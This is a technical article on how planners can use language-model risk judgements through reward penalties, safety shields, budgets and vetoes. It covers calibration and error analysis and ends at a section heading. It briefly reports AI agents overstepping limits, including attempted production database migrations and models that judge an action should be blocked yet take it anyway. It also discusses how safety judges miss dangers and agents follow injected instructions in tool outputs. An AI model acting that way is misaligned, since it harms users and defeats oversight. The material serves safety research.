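# Safety shields versus reward penalties for combining language-model risk judgements with planning objectives

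## Planners, risk verdicts and the ways to join them

An automated planner chooses actions, or whole plans, by comparing numbers that predict how well each will turn out. Those numbers usually measure success at a task, such as delivering a package or repairing a program, and rarely cover everything that could go wrong. A language model can help by reading a description of a plan and rating its dangers with a word ("high"), a score out of ten or a rough probability of harm. But a planner cannot weigh a word against a number, and even a well-founded probability does not determine how much reward would justify a given risk. Someone therefore has to decide how the planner should use the rating.

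A reward penalty lowers a plan's value for the risk that the language model finds in it. A safety shield removes dangerous actions before the planner compares its options. The other main candidates are budgets on expected harm, rankings that put safety first, and simple vetoes on single actions. All of these methods rely on a judge, a language model (or a vision-language model, which also takes images) that assesses the risk of an action or plan. The judge outputs a risk verdict. The designer derives a cost from this verdict, which is a number that represents harm and is kept separate from the task reward.

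### States, actions and expected return

A planner's task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines this process by five components. The first two are a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

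*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid. The state is the drone's cell, and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. A southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain. From one cell, a move north takes the drone to the next cell north with probability p, and to the northeast cell, where a building stands, with probability 1 − p. The drone earns a reward when it reaches its target.

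A policy π gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its expected return is

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the chances in the world and in the policy itself. An optimal policy is one with the largest expected return.

Planners look for that optimum in two ways. In *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) distinguish them by what they store. Search at run time simulates forward from the current state and temporarily keeps a solution for only the states at hand. Reinforcement learning stores a solution for all states and improves it over many trials. Both address the same decision problem, and some systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, combine a stored solution with a model for looking ahead. Moerland and colleagues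 reserve the word "planning" for search, but in the broader sense a trained policy also comes from a planner, because training selects by predicted value as well.

The judge's role in a search differs from its role in training a policy mostly in timing. A search can consult the judge about each candidate before acting, whereas a policy learns from the verdicts during training. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) takes the second approach. It prompts a language model to write a Python function that returns 0 for a safe observation and 1 for an unsafe one, and the policy learns from the cost this function supplies.

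### Why the reward leaves out most harms

A planner gives no weight to anything that its reward omits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that an objective covering one task in a large environment is therefore indifferent to everything else there, including things that it would be harmful to change. Adding the missing harms to the reward is hard because there are so many possible side effects, even though rewarding the task itself, such as making a widget, may be easy (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). Hand-written prohibitions are usually incomplete, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) warns that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps.

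*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to the older problem of writing contracts, because neither a reward's designer nor the parties to a contract can think of every contingency. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally separates the reward function for what the designer really prefers from the proxy that the agent optimises.

A language model that has learned from a great deal of human writing can often recognise hazards that are not on the designers' list because nobody foresaw them, though it does so imperfectly. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, give examples of household rules that nobody could list in full: a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts, and a wine glass must be carried upright. On their benchmark,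 they measured at most 84.3% agreement with human labels, and that was with a set of written safety rules in the prompt.

People who are asked to approve every action may let most dangerous ones through. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of requests in the manual mode of Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands on a user's computer. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one planted dangerous command, the testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and Anthropic's language-model judge stopped 89%. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product, so the size of the gap may not carry over to careful engineers. It is still plausible that people approve too readily when asked often, since the share of dangerous commands the testers stopped fell from about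 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

### An example: three ways to migrate a database

Suppose that an agent must move a company's customer database to a new system, and that its planner has found three plans.

| Plan | What the agent does | Reward | True probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Migrates the live database directly | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | Copies the database first, then migrates | 8 | 0.01 |
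| C | Drafts the migration for a person to run | 3 | 0 |

Serious harm might be the permanent loss of customer records. If that harm has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a plan's expected cost is its probability of harm. Going from plan A to plan B gives up 2 points of reward and removes four percentage points of risk. Going from B to C gives up 5 more points of reward to remove the last percentage point of risk.

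The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database (one that serves real users) among the past misbehaviours of its own agents. A judge now vets commands by default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, an approach similar to Plan C.

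A planner given only the reward column picks A. It has no access to the harm column, but it can get the judge's estimates of those values. The estimates may be consistently too high or too low, may vary randomly, or may always miss some kind of danger.

### Five formulations

Let c(s, a) be the cost that the designer derives from the verdict on action a in state s, and let C(π) be the expected total cost of policy π, with the same discounting as the return. The five formulations are then:

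| Formulation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise R(π) − λ C(π) | Every unit of expected cost takes a fixed amount λ, the penalty weight, off the value of the policy. |
| Budget | Maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d | The policy earns as much as it can while its expected cost stays within the budget d. |
| Lexicographic order | Maximise R(π) among policies with C(π) ≤ C_min + σ | Reward decides only among policies whose expected cost is within the slack σ of C_min, the lowest that any policy achieves. |
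| Veto | Allow a in s only if c(s, a) ≤ θ | The planner may not take any single action whose judged risk exceeds the threshold θ. |
| Shield | Allow a in s only if p_h(s, a) ≤ ε | The planner may take an action only if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the probability p_h of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε. |

Even when the true probabilities are known, these rules do not all lead to the same plan for the database, and the result also depends on the value the designer sets for λ, d, σ, θ or ε.

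The budget formula defines what Kushwaha and colleagues call a constrained Markov decision process. Their survey also covers limits that must hold at every time step, which is what a veto imposes. The shield condition comes from Könighofer and colleagues, who sort safe reinforcement learning methods into those that reshape the reward, those that add a separate cost function and those that block actions. The lexicographic order has no obvious place in that scheme. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define that order for any number of ranked objectives and call it "qualitatively different" from maximising one reward under a constraint on another. One practical difference is that a budget requires the designer to name an attainable level of safety in advance. A lexicographic order doesn't require this, because it compares every policy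 with the safest one available.

The formulations also differ when no option is safe. A penalty still ranks the options, and a lexicographic order still starts from the safest policy. A budget that no policy can meet has no solution, and Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot exist where no safe action does, so in practice somebody has to relax the requirement. The migration agent avoids this difficulty because Plan C has zero risk.

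Penalties are the most familiar of the five. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes subtracting a constant for failure as common practice in reinforcement learning, with the constant usually set by rule of thumb. According to *From Words to Safety* (2025), most methods that bring language into robotics treat safety as a soft cost in the optimisation or leave it out, and only a handful derive strict constraints from language.

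Most of this theory predates language-model judges and assumes a better source of information. Massiani and colleagues apply the penalty when the system actually enters a failure state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the 2017 paper that brought shields to reinforcement learning, identifies their main drawback as the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. A judge can supply this information, but only as an opinion formed before the event. Any guarantee about the cost c then applies to the judge's opinion of harm, and to actual harm only to the extent that the opinion is right.

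### The quality of the verdict and the use of it

The accuracy of the judge's verdict is separate from how well the planner uses it. An excellent estimate of 0.05 for Plan A doesn't help if the penalty weight is so small that the planner chooses A anyway. A crude judge that flags every live migration as dangerous may do little damage if the planner responds by making a copy first.

Many systems nonetheless answer both questions together. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a tool that checks the actions of AI agents before they run, the judge returns a risk level, a decision (allow, warn, block or review) and a confidence between 0 and 1 in one reply. A developer who kept the risk level and ignored the decision would still inherit a tolerance for risk, because the judge is instructed to flag only "genuinely risky actions". The cost-writing prompt in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning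 Safe Policies Offline* instead builds in caution. It specifies a function that is "a little more conservative" and may count near-violations as unsafe. A designer who then sets a tight budget on that cost applies the same caution twice, perhaps without noticing.

*DreamGuard* (2026), another run-time guard for agents, uses one component to predict how the situation will develop and score the hazard, and a separate rule to choose the response based on the scores. The rule lets the action pass, blocks it, or holds it when the evidence is weak or risk has been building up over several steps. A developer can therefore change the rule without changing the risk estimate.

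Experimental evidence also supports asking a model about risk separately from asking it for an action. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the harm was apparent only from what the screens showed. Adding one sentence to the user's instruction that stated the hazard, with the pages unchanged, cut harmful actions by between 16 and 81 percentage points across ten configurations of general-purpose models, to between 1.1% and 22.0%. For two models built specially for computer use, the rates were still 71.6% and 50.7% with the added sentence. The general-purpose models could therefore recognise the harm, but did not infer it from the screens while working on the task. A separate risk judge would face a harder test, because it would have to find the hazard that the added sentence supplied.

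A test that records only whether the final action was safe does not show which of these failures occurred. *AURA-Eval* (2026) therefore stops an agent's run at a critical decision, has the model produce its next thought and action, and scores recognition of the risk separately from the response to it. When its scenarios removed the check before execution, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. That figure alone does not show whether the models missed the changed risk or recognised it and acted anyway.

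Claude Code's judge illustrates both questions in a deployed product. Anthropic reports a false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that the judge flags) of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, and a miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that it passes) of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. These rates measure only the judge, and the effect of a false alarm also depends on how the system handles a refusal. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path, and stops for a human after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If every refusal ended the session, the same 0.4% rate would be a serious nuisance on long tasks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that something the user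 had said earlier gave permission for it, so a more accurate probability of harm would not have stopped those commands.

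## What a language model's risk verdict says and how it goes wrong

A judge can rate an action's risk with an ordinal label, which is a word from an ordered scale such as low, medium and high. It can also give a yes-or-no flag for whether the action is unsafe, or a numerical probability of harm.

A developer who can see the probabilities behind the model's words has another option. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, turn these probabilities into a score for a judge whose only answers are ALLOW and BLOCK:

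m = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK).

At m = 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at m = −3 BLOCK is about twenty times as likely as ALLOW. The score distinguishes a narrow BLOCK from a strong one, which a flag can't do, but it is not a probability of harm. A judge may give BLOCK a probability near 1 for an action that has a one-in-twenty chance of destroying data, and that verdict may be right.

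Some judges compare two plans instead of rating one. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge two complete records of an agent's work on the same task and asks which is better, or whether they are the same. This comparison needs no absolute scale, but a dangerous plan still wins if the other is more dangerous. The verdict also reflects more than risk here, because the judge is instructed to prefer helpful completion over refusal in borderline cases.

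### Turning "medium" into 0.5

Suppose a judge labels the three database plans medium (A), low (B) and low (C), and the designer converts low, medium and high into 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The labels already omit the difference between B, which has a 0.01 probability of serious harm, and C, which has none. The conversion then makes A's risk 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the gap between A and B 0.4 instead of 0.04. The values 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3 would fit the labels equally well, since the labels give only an order. The arbitrary choice of values matters once a planner adds or multiplies them. For example, two medium steps at 0.5 each add up to 1, the same as certain harm.

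A better conversion table helps only if the judge matches its words to probabilities in a stable way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this with nine models. Each prompt contained 100 numbers drawn around a known probability, from 0.05 to 0.95, and the model had to choose among seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A model lost marks for giving a lower probability a stronger phrase than it gave a higher one, and for leaving phrases unused. The models mostly repeated their own choices but did poorly on this measure, and the subject (a flood, a cancer, a restaurant) affected the results. Giving them the exact probability reduced the effect of the subject but did not cure the miscalibration, so at least part of the fault lay in the choice of words. Six of the nine models were small, with eight billion parameters or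 fewer. The lowest probability tested was also five times Plan B's, and planners often have to compare risks below 0.05.

A model can also base its label on the wrong evidence. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), on software that looks for security holes, describes a model that grades an attack that extracted no data as "critical" and a flaw that leaked administrators' passwords as "low". A program that receives only the label has to treat it as certain.

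### Probability and severity

"High risk" may mean that harm is likely or that it would be severe. Some scoring schemes don't separate the two. The safety rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), runs from 3 (no risk) to 0 (likely severe harm) and gives a score of 1 to both likely mild harm and possible severe harm.

Plan A, with its 5% chance of permanent data loss, would score 1. So would a plan with an 80% chance of an hour's outage that everyone recovers from. If permanent loss has a severity of 1 and the outage 0.01, the expected harms are 0.05 and 0.008, so one plan is about six times worse than the other despite having the same score. A designer who needs the expected harm can ask the judge for the probability pᵢ of each kind of harm, choose a severity kᵢ for each, and add up the products pᵢkᵢ. The judge then supplies only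 the probabilities, and the designer decides how bad each harm is.

### Ranking, calibration and error rates

The table below shows the probability of harm that a hypothetical judge gave for each of 100 actions, 12 of which turned out to be harmful.

| Stated probability | Actions | Harmful | Harmless | Observed share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 49 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0.10 |
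| 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |

Researchers usually measure ranking ability with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. This judge has an AUROC of 0.82.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that harm follows about 80% of the verdicts of 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into groups and averages the mismatch:

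ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated probability in group b − observed frequency in group b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.26, which is poor. If the designer replaces 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the observed 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40, the ECE on these actions falls to zero and the AUROC does not move. The reverse case also exists. A judge that answers 0.12 for every action is perfectly calibrated on this set and useless for choosing between plans.

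The false alarm rate and the miss rate depend on both the judge and the threshold the designer picks. If the system flags every verdict of 0.5 or above, it raises false alarms on 39 of the 88 harmless actions (44%) and misses 1 of the 12 harmful ones (8%). If it flags only verdicts of 0.9, the false alarm rate falls to 14% and the miss rate rises to 33%.

Calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose harmless actions become ten times as frequent and the judge scores each kind of action as before. Its false alarm rate, miss rate and AUROC stay the same, but the group scored 0.9 now holds 8 harmful actions among 128, or 6% instead of 40%. Safety benchmarks contain far more danger than ordinary work, so a judge calibrated on a benchmark will tend to overstate risk in use.

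### Scale error, random error and blind spots

Judges go wrong in ways that damage a planner differently. A scale error keeps the order of the risks but makes all of them too high or too low. Random error varies by chance from one verdict to the next. A blind spot recurs on every instance of some kind of dangerous action. For the database plans, they might look like this:

| Judge | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
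|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Scale error, ten times too high | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Scale error, ten times too low | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Random error, one possible set of verdicts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Blind spot for live migrations | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

A scale error doesn't change the AUROC, but it shows up in the ECE or as an imbalance between the two error rates at a fixed threshold. Random error lowers the AUROC because it reverses the order of some pairs of actions. Averaging n repeated verdicts reduces the typical random error by a factor of √n if the errors are independent. Repetition doesn't correct a blind spot, because the judge gives Plan A a zero every time.

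Blind spots are also the hardest to find in summary figures. The single miss in the table of 100 actions gives a seemingly tolerable miss rate of 8%, but if that action deleted a backup and the judge passes every backup deletion, the miss rate for backup deletions is 100%. The misses of Claude Code's judge described earlier are somewhat similar, since most of those examined came from wrongly inferring the user's permission.

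### Good ranking with a useless threshold

Chen and colleagues found something close to a pure scale error. They worked with three open-weight models in a simulated workplace, where a policy allowed some tool calls and forbade others. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell safe from unsafe cases while the model judged an action. They then applied the probe unchanged while the model chose its next action. The results below use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases. Chance is 0.5.

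| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, inherited threshold | Balanced accuracy, reset threshold | AUROC on unseen scenario families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 | 0.875 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 | 0.756 |

The ranking was almost perfect, but the inherited threshold put nearly all cases on the same side. Resetting the threshold with 12 labelled scenarios in each round of the test recovered most of the accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy under the old threshold would have discarded this ranking.

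The last column comes from a separate, stricter test on kinds of scenario absent from the probe's training. The ranking itself got worse there, which no new threshold can repair. The figures are also the best that Chen and colleagues found across each model's layers. They concern internal signals and compliance with a written policy, so a judge's written verdicts on real harm may not show such a clear pattern. Still, simple corrections also reduce scale errors in other risk scores. In *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for tool-using agents, fitting a curve to the outputs of a small statistical risk scorer cut its ECE about 6.5-fold.

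The same experiments give a reason to enforce a verdict from outside the agent. In 16 of 60 held-out cases where the action was possible but forbidden, Qwen correctly judged that the system should block the action but still preferred to take it. Mistral did the same in 35 cases and Gemma in all 60.

### Verdicts that depend on the question

Small changes in the prompt can alter a verdict more than a real difference in risk would. In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) built 492 risky tasks for agents that operate a computer, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent intended to do something risky. They then varied whether the judge's prompt asked about the agent's awareness of the risk alone or about awareness and intention together, whether it included worked examples, and whether it included a screenshot.

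For an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changing the prompt raised the share of unsafe runs on files that contain harmful instructions from 43.5% to 87.0%, or from 10 to 20 of the 23 tasks in that category. The average over all thirteen categories moved only between 84.6% and 86.9%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt has a relatively minor effect. That is fair for the average, but shifts in individual categories can cancel out. Under the same prompt, adding the screenshot lowered the rate for harmful files from 69.6% to 43.5% and raised the rate for office documents from 63.6% to 100%. For a planner choosing between a file operation and a document edit, the risk ranking of the two would have reversed, so the error is not only one of scale.

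Part of the variation came from asking different questions. In one step, the agent only opened a note in a text editor. The verdict was unsafe when the prompt covered only awareness and safe when it also covered intention. The second verdict is more sensible for that step, but a designer who stores both as "risk = 1" or "risk = 0" could not tell from those values that the questions were different.

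The error rate for a whole run also depends on how the verdicts on its steps are combined. Yang and colleagues count a run of up to 15 steps as unsafe if the judge flags any one of them. Under this rule, a judge with a 5% false alarm rate per step and independent errors would flag more than half of all harmless 15-step runs.

Comparative verdicts are sensitive to the order of presentation. In one training run by Agarwal and colleagues, the judge preferred the first record in about 60% of comparisons. Because they had randomised the order, this preference favoured no record on average and acted as random error in the reward. If the cautious plan had always been shown second, the same preference would have consistently biased the reward against caution.

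Despite this noise, a policy may learn more from comparisons than from flags. Agarwal and colleagues score each of four attempts at a task by its wins against the other three, which separates attempts that would all get the same flag. Their model followed malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs in 33% of tests when trained with comparisons, and in 44% when trained with a flag of "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The flag result comes from a single training run, but it lies outside the 95% confidence interval from six repeated runs with comparisons.

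### Dangers that a judge knows about and misses

Tang and colleagues tested whether models recognise in practice the risks that they know in principle. They collected 328 records of agents taking risky actions in simulated environments and tested nine models on each case in two ways. The knowledge test gave a short description, for example that a user had a nearly full disk and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. The identification test gave the full record of instructions, tool calls and results. Every model recognised more than 98% of the risks in the descriptions, but only between 60.4% and 88.4% in the full records, with an average of 78.2%.

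One of their examples suggests how this happens. An agent proposed to share financial data, and a judge that read the full record flagged the date range. When the same language model first condensed the record and the proposed action into an abstract description, the judge identified the real problem, that the agent would send sensitive information without the user's consent. The full record had also contained the evidence of this danger, but among many other details.

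The gap between the two tests probably reflects recognition only partly, because a phrase such as "without checking whether they were important" already points to the hazard, much as the added sentence did for the computer-use agents in *SEAM*. All 328 cases were also risky, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100% on both tests. This makes the models hard to compare. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest open model in the test, flagged 85.1% of the risks in full records and GPT-4 only 60.4%, but without harmless records there is no way to tell whether Llama was better at recognising risk or just more likely to answer yes.

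The miss rates may also be too low. Tang and colleagues used a language model to select the risky records before checking them by hand, so harms that this model could not detect were unlikely to enter the test. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better, since the gap between knowing about a risk and identifying it shrank slightly as general ability increased. The results show that a judge's good answers to abstract questions about danger are weak evidence that it will catch the same danger in a long record. They do not show that the misses cluster by type, which a true blind spot requires.

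### Estimating a graded risk by sampling

Language models can state well-calibrated probabilities under favourable conditions. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on cybersecurity tasks. Most of their estimates were close, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But the panels had seen other agents' success rates on the same tasks. A model asked to judge the risk of a particular database migration rarely has such comparable cases.

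Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, create the missing frequencies by sampling. Their system estimates the risk that a chatbot's half-written answer will turn out unsafe. To build the training data, they stop the chatbot after a few tokens and let it finish the answer 16 separate times. A second model, which they call CalibEval, marks each finished answer as safe (0) or unsafe (1). The risk of the half-written answer is the share marked unsafe:

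risk = (1/16) × (J₁ + J₂ + … + J₁₆),

where Jₙ is the mark for the n-th completion. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the risk is 0.25. ProbGuard then learns to predict this share from the user's prompt and the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at each step so far. At run time it needs no sampling and returns a graded risk where an ordinary safety filter would return a label.

On one of three datasets, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 after ten tokens from Qwen3-8B. The ECE was 0.169 for probabilities that a model stated in words and 0.098 for the best of the thirteen competing methods. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it had learned to predict the same kind of sampled share that the test used as its reference, whereas several competitors had learned to classify finished answers. A low ECE here means agreement with CalibEval's ratings of sampled text. For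 an agent's actions, the samples would also have to include how the environment responds, and the reliability of those samples is a separate problem.

The choice of the model that marks the samples matters a great deal for small risks. Huang and colleagues measured a miss rate of 5.6% and a false alarm rate of 5.8% for CalibEval on 1,000 labelled answers. GPT-5 missed only 0.4% but raised false alarms on 41.4% of the safe ones. If p is the true share of unsafe samples, the expected measured share is

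p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

Plans A and B have true risks of 0.05 and 0.01. With CalibEval's error rates, these would appear as about 0.10 and 0.07, and with GPT-5's, as 0.44 and 0.42. GPT-5 misses almost nothing, but its false alarms obscure the fivefold difference between the plans.

Sixteen samples are also too few for rare harms. Even if every sample is marked correctly, 44% of such sets will contain no unsafe sample when the risk is 5%, and 85% will contain none when it is 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe outcome, a designer would need 59 samples for Plan A's level of risk and 299 for Plan B's. ProbGuard can reduce some of this noise by learning from many half-written answers, but a planner that sampled the outcomes of one new plan would need the full number of samples.

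## Subtracting a penalty from the reward

A planner with a reward penalty picks the plan with the highest value of reward − λ × judged risk, where λ is the penalty weight. If judged risk is a probability of serious harm, λ is the number of reward points subtracted when that harm is judged certain. At λ = 80, a 5% risk lowers a plan's value by 4 points and a 1% risk lowers it by 0.8.

With the true probabilities, the three database plans are worth 10 − 0.05λ (A), 8 − 0.01λ (B) and 3 (C). Plans A and B tie at λ = 50, where A's 2 extra points of reward equal the penalty for its 4 extra percentage points of risk. Plans B and C tie at λ = 500. The planner therefore chooses A when λ is below 50, B when it is between 50 and 500, and C when it is above 500.

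| Penalty weight | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3 | A |
| 80 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 3 | B |
| 800 | −30.0 | 0.0 | 3 | C |

To set λ, the designer has to express the harm of losing customer records in the same units as the task reward. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on what they see, tried weights from 0.1 to 2, and the resulting agents differed widely in how much reward they earned and how much harm they caused. Manual tuning produced some good trade-offs, but a fixed weight could not make an agent meet a given safety budget, so some methods adjust the weight during training.

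### When a finite penalty guarantees safety

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty p for entering a failure state can make the optimal policy completely safe. The proof rests on these premises:

| Premise | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Some policy can avoid failure forever from the starting state. | Otherwise no penalty can produce a safe policy. |
| The same action in the same state always has the same result. | A safe policy then never fails through bad luck. |
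| Rewards have a finite upper and lower limit. | A policy heading for failure can collect only so much on the way. |
| Once failure is unavoidable, it comes within T steps. | Discounting cannot shrink the penalty to nothing. |
| The penalty falls on failure states and nowhere else. | Every unsafe policy pays it and no safe policy does. |
| The planner finds an exactly optimal policy. | An approximate planner may overrate an unsafe state. |

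An unsafe policy eventually loses at least γᵀp, because the penalty comes at most T steps after failure becomes unavoidable. Its gains before then are bounded, so when p exceeds some finite threshold p*, every unsafe policy has a lower value than the best safe one. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so raising p further doesn't change their ranking.

The threshold can still be high, since it grows with 1/γᵀ. At γ = 0.9, this factor is about 8 for T = 20 and 194 for T = 50. The threshold also depends on the task reward. In a satellite simulation, Massiani and colleagues needed only a token penalty when they rewarded only the correct, stable orbit. When they rewarded any position near that orbit, whatever the satellite's speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for one step.

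"Safe" in this theorem means zero risk. Among the database plans, only C meets that standard, so the guarantee supports a weight above 500 but not the choice of B at a weight of 80. If every plan carried some risk, Massiani and colleagues would expect the penalty to make the planner give up useful reward. They leave open whether the guarantee holds for policies stored in neural networks, which only approximate the optimum.

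### What changes when a judge supplies the signal

A language-model judge violates the premise about where the penalty falls. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of that premise in *Viability of Future Actions*. The penalty may depend on any cost signal, including one that gives an early warning, as long as the expected total cost is positive for every unsafe policy and zero for every safe one.

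A blind spot violates this condition because some unsafe policy has a total cost of zero, and no weight can change that. A false alarm violates it by giving some safe policy a positive total cost, so a larger penalty can push the planner away from the best safe policy. A constant scale error leaves the condition intact because zero costs stay zero and positive costs stay positive. If the judge halves every risk, the designer can still reach Plan C, but only with a weight above 1,000 instead of 500.

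The 2025 paper also extends the theorem to policies that keep some randomness. Many reinforcement-learning methods add a bonus equal to a temperature, α, times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe.

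Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues prove two weaker guarantees. As long as failure is still avoidable, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen limit. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is safe. For the database at λ = 600 and α = 1, C is the most likely choice, but the policy still picks B 27% of the time. Reducing that to below 1% requires a λ of about 960.

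A higher temperature requires a higher penalty to keep the same level of safety, but the most likely action tends to stay further from failure. In simulations of a one-legged robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states, higher temperatures made the robot better at withstanding disturbances. Training also began to produce a second solution, in which the robot stood still.

### Scale errors act like a different weight

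If the judge multiplies every risk by k, the planner behaves as though the weight were kλ. At λ = 80, the planner should pick Plan B. But if the judge halves every risk, Plan A scores 10 − 0.025 × 80 = 8 and Plan B scores 7.6, so the planner picks Plan A.

At this weight, B remains the choice as long as the reported risks are between 0.625 and 6.25 times the true ones. A weight of 158 would allow for an error of about 3.2 times in either direction, and no other weight allows for as large an error in both. The tenfold errors considered earlier would still change the choice. If the scale error is constant and the designer can measure it, dividing the weight by k corrects it exactly.

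The weight is harder to choose when the verdicts have no absolute scale. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, had a language model rate about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe). They treat risk as relative, with no physical meaning in its absolute value. Such ratings can indicate that a cup is riskier near a laptop than near a book, but they don't determine how long a detour a planner should accept to avoid the extra risk.

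### False alarms are a charge on activity

Suppose the judge returns flags, and each flag subtracts 50 points from a plan's reward. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's judge, each harmless action loses an average of 0.2 points. A plan with 40 harmless actions therefore loses an average of 8 points, and a plan with four loses 0.8. This 7.2-point difference comes from the plans' length, not their danger, and it is larger than the gap in reward between plans A and C.

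If Plan B took 40 actions and Plan C took four, penalties from false alarms alone would leave B worth 0 points and C worth 2.2. A search that has the verdicts in advance may find a way around the flagged actions. A policy trained on many tasks instead learns the average penalty and gradually takes fewer actions. The designer could add back 0.2 points per action, but that would reward pointless activity if the actual false alarm rate were lower than assumed.

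Some false alarms come from deliberate caution. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, a cost function written by a language model flagged 40% of safe samples from one task. The researchers had asked for 10% to 30%, and the model's function flagged anything within about 45 cm of a hazard or 60 cm of a pillar. A robot can avoid these penalties by keeping its distance where there is room, which it can't do with random flags. Despite this caution, cost functions generated this way could still misclassify some of 100 unsafe samples.

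Heavy penalties can make an agent inactive even when the signal is accurate. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot had to press a button under greatly increased collision penalties. One standard method learned to avoid touching the object and earned almost no reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tightened the limit on harm until the agent stopped moving. The paper treats tightening this limit as equivalent to penalising failures more.

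These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the optimal policy, not how a learner reaches it. An agent that meets heavy penalties early may stop exploring before it finds the safe way to do the task. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large weights can make the learning signal noisier. It also notes that smooth penalties usually enforce a limit exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. For example, squaring the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit leaves almost no penalty for small violations.

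### Blind spots cost nothing at any weight

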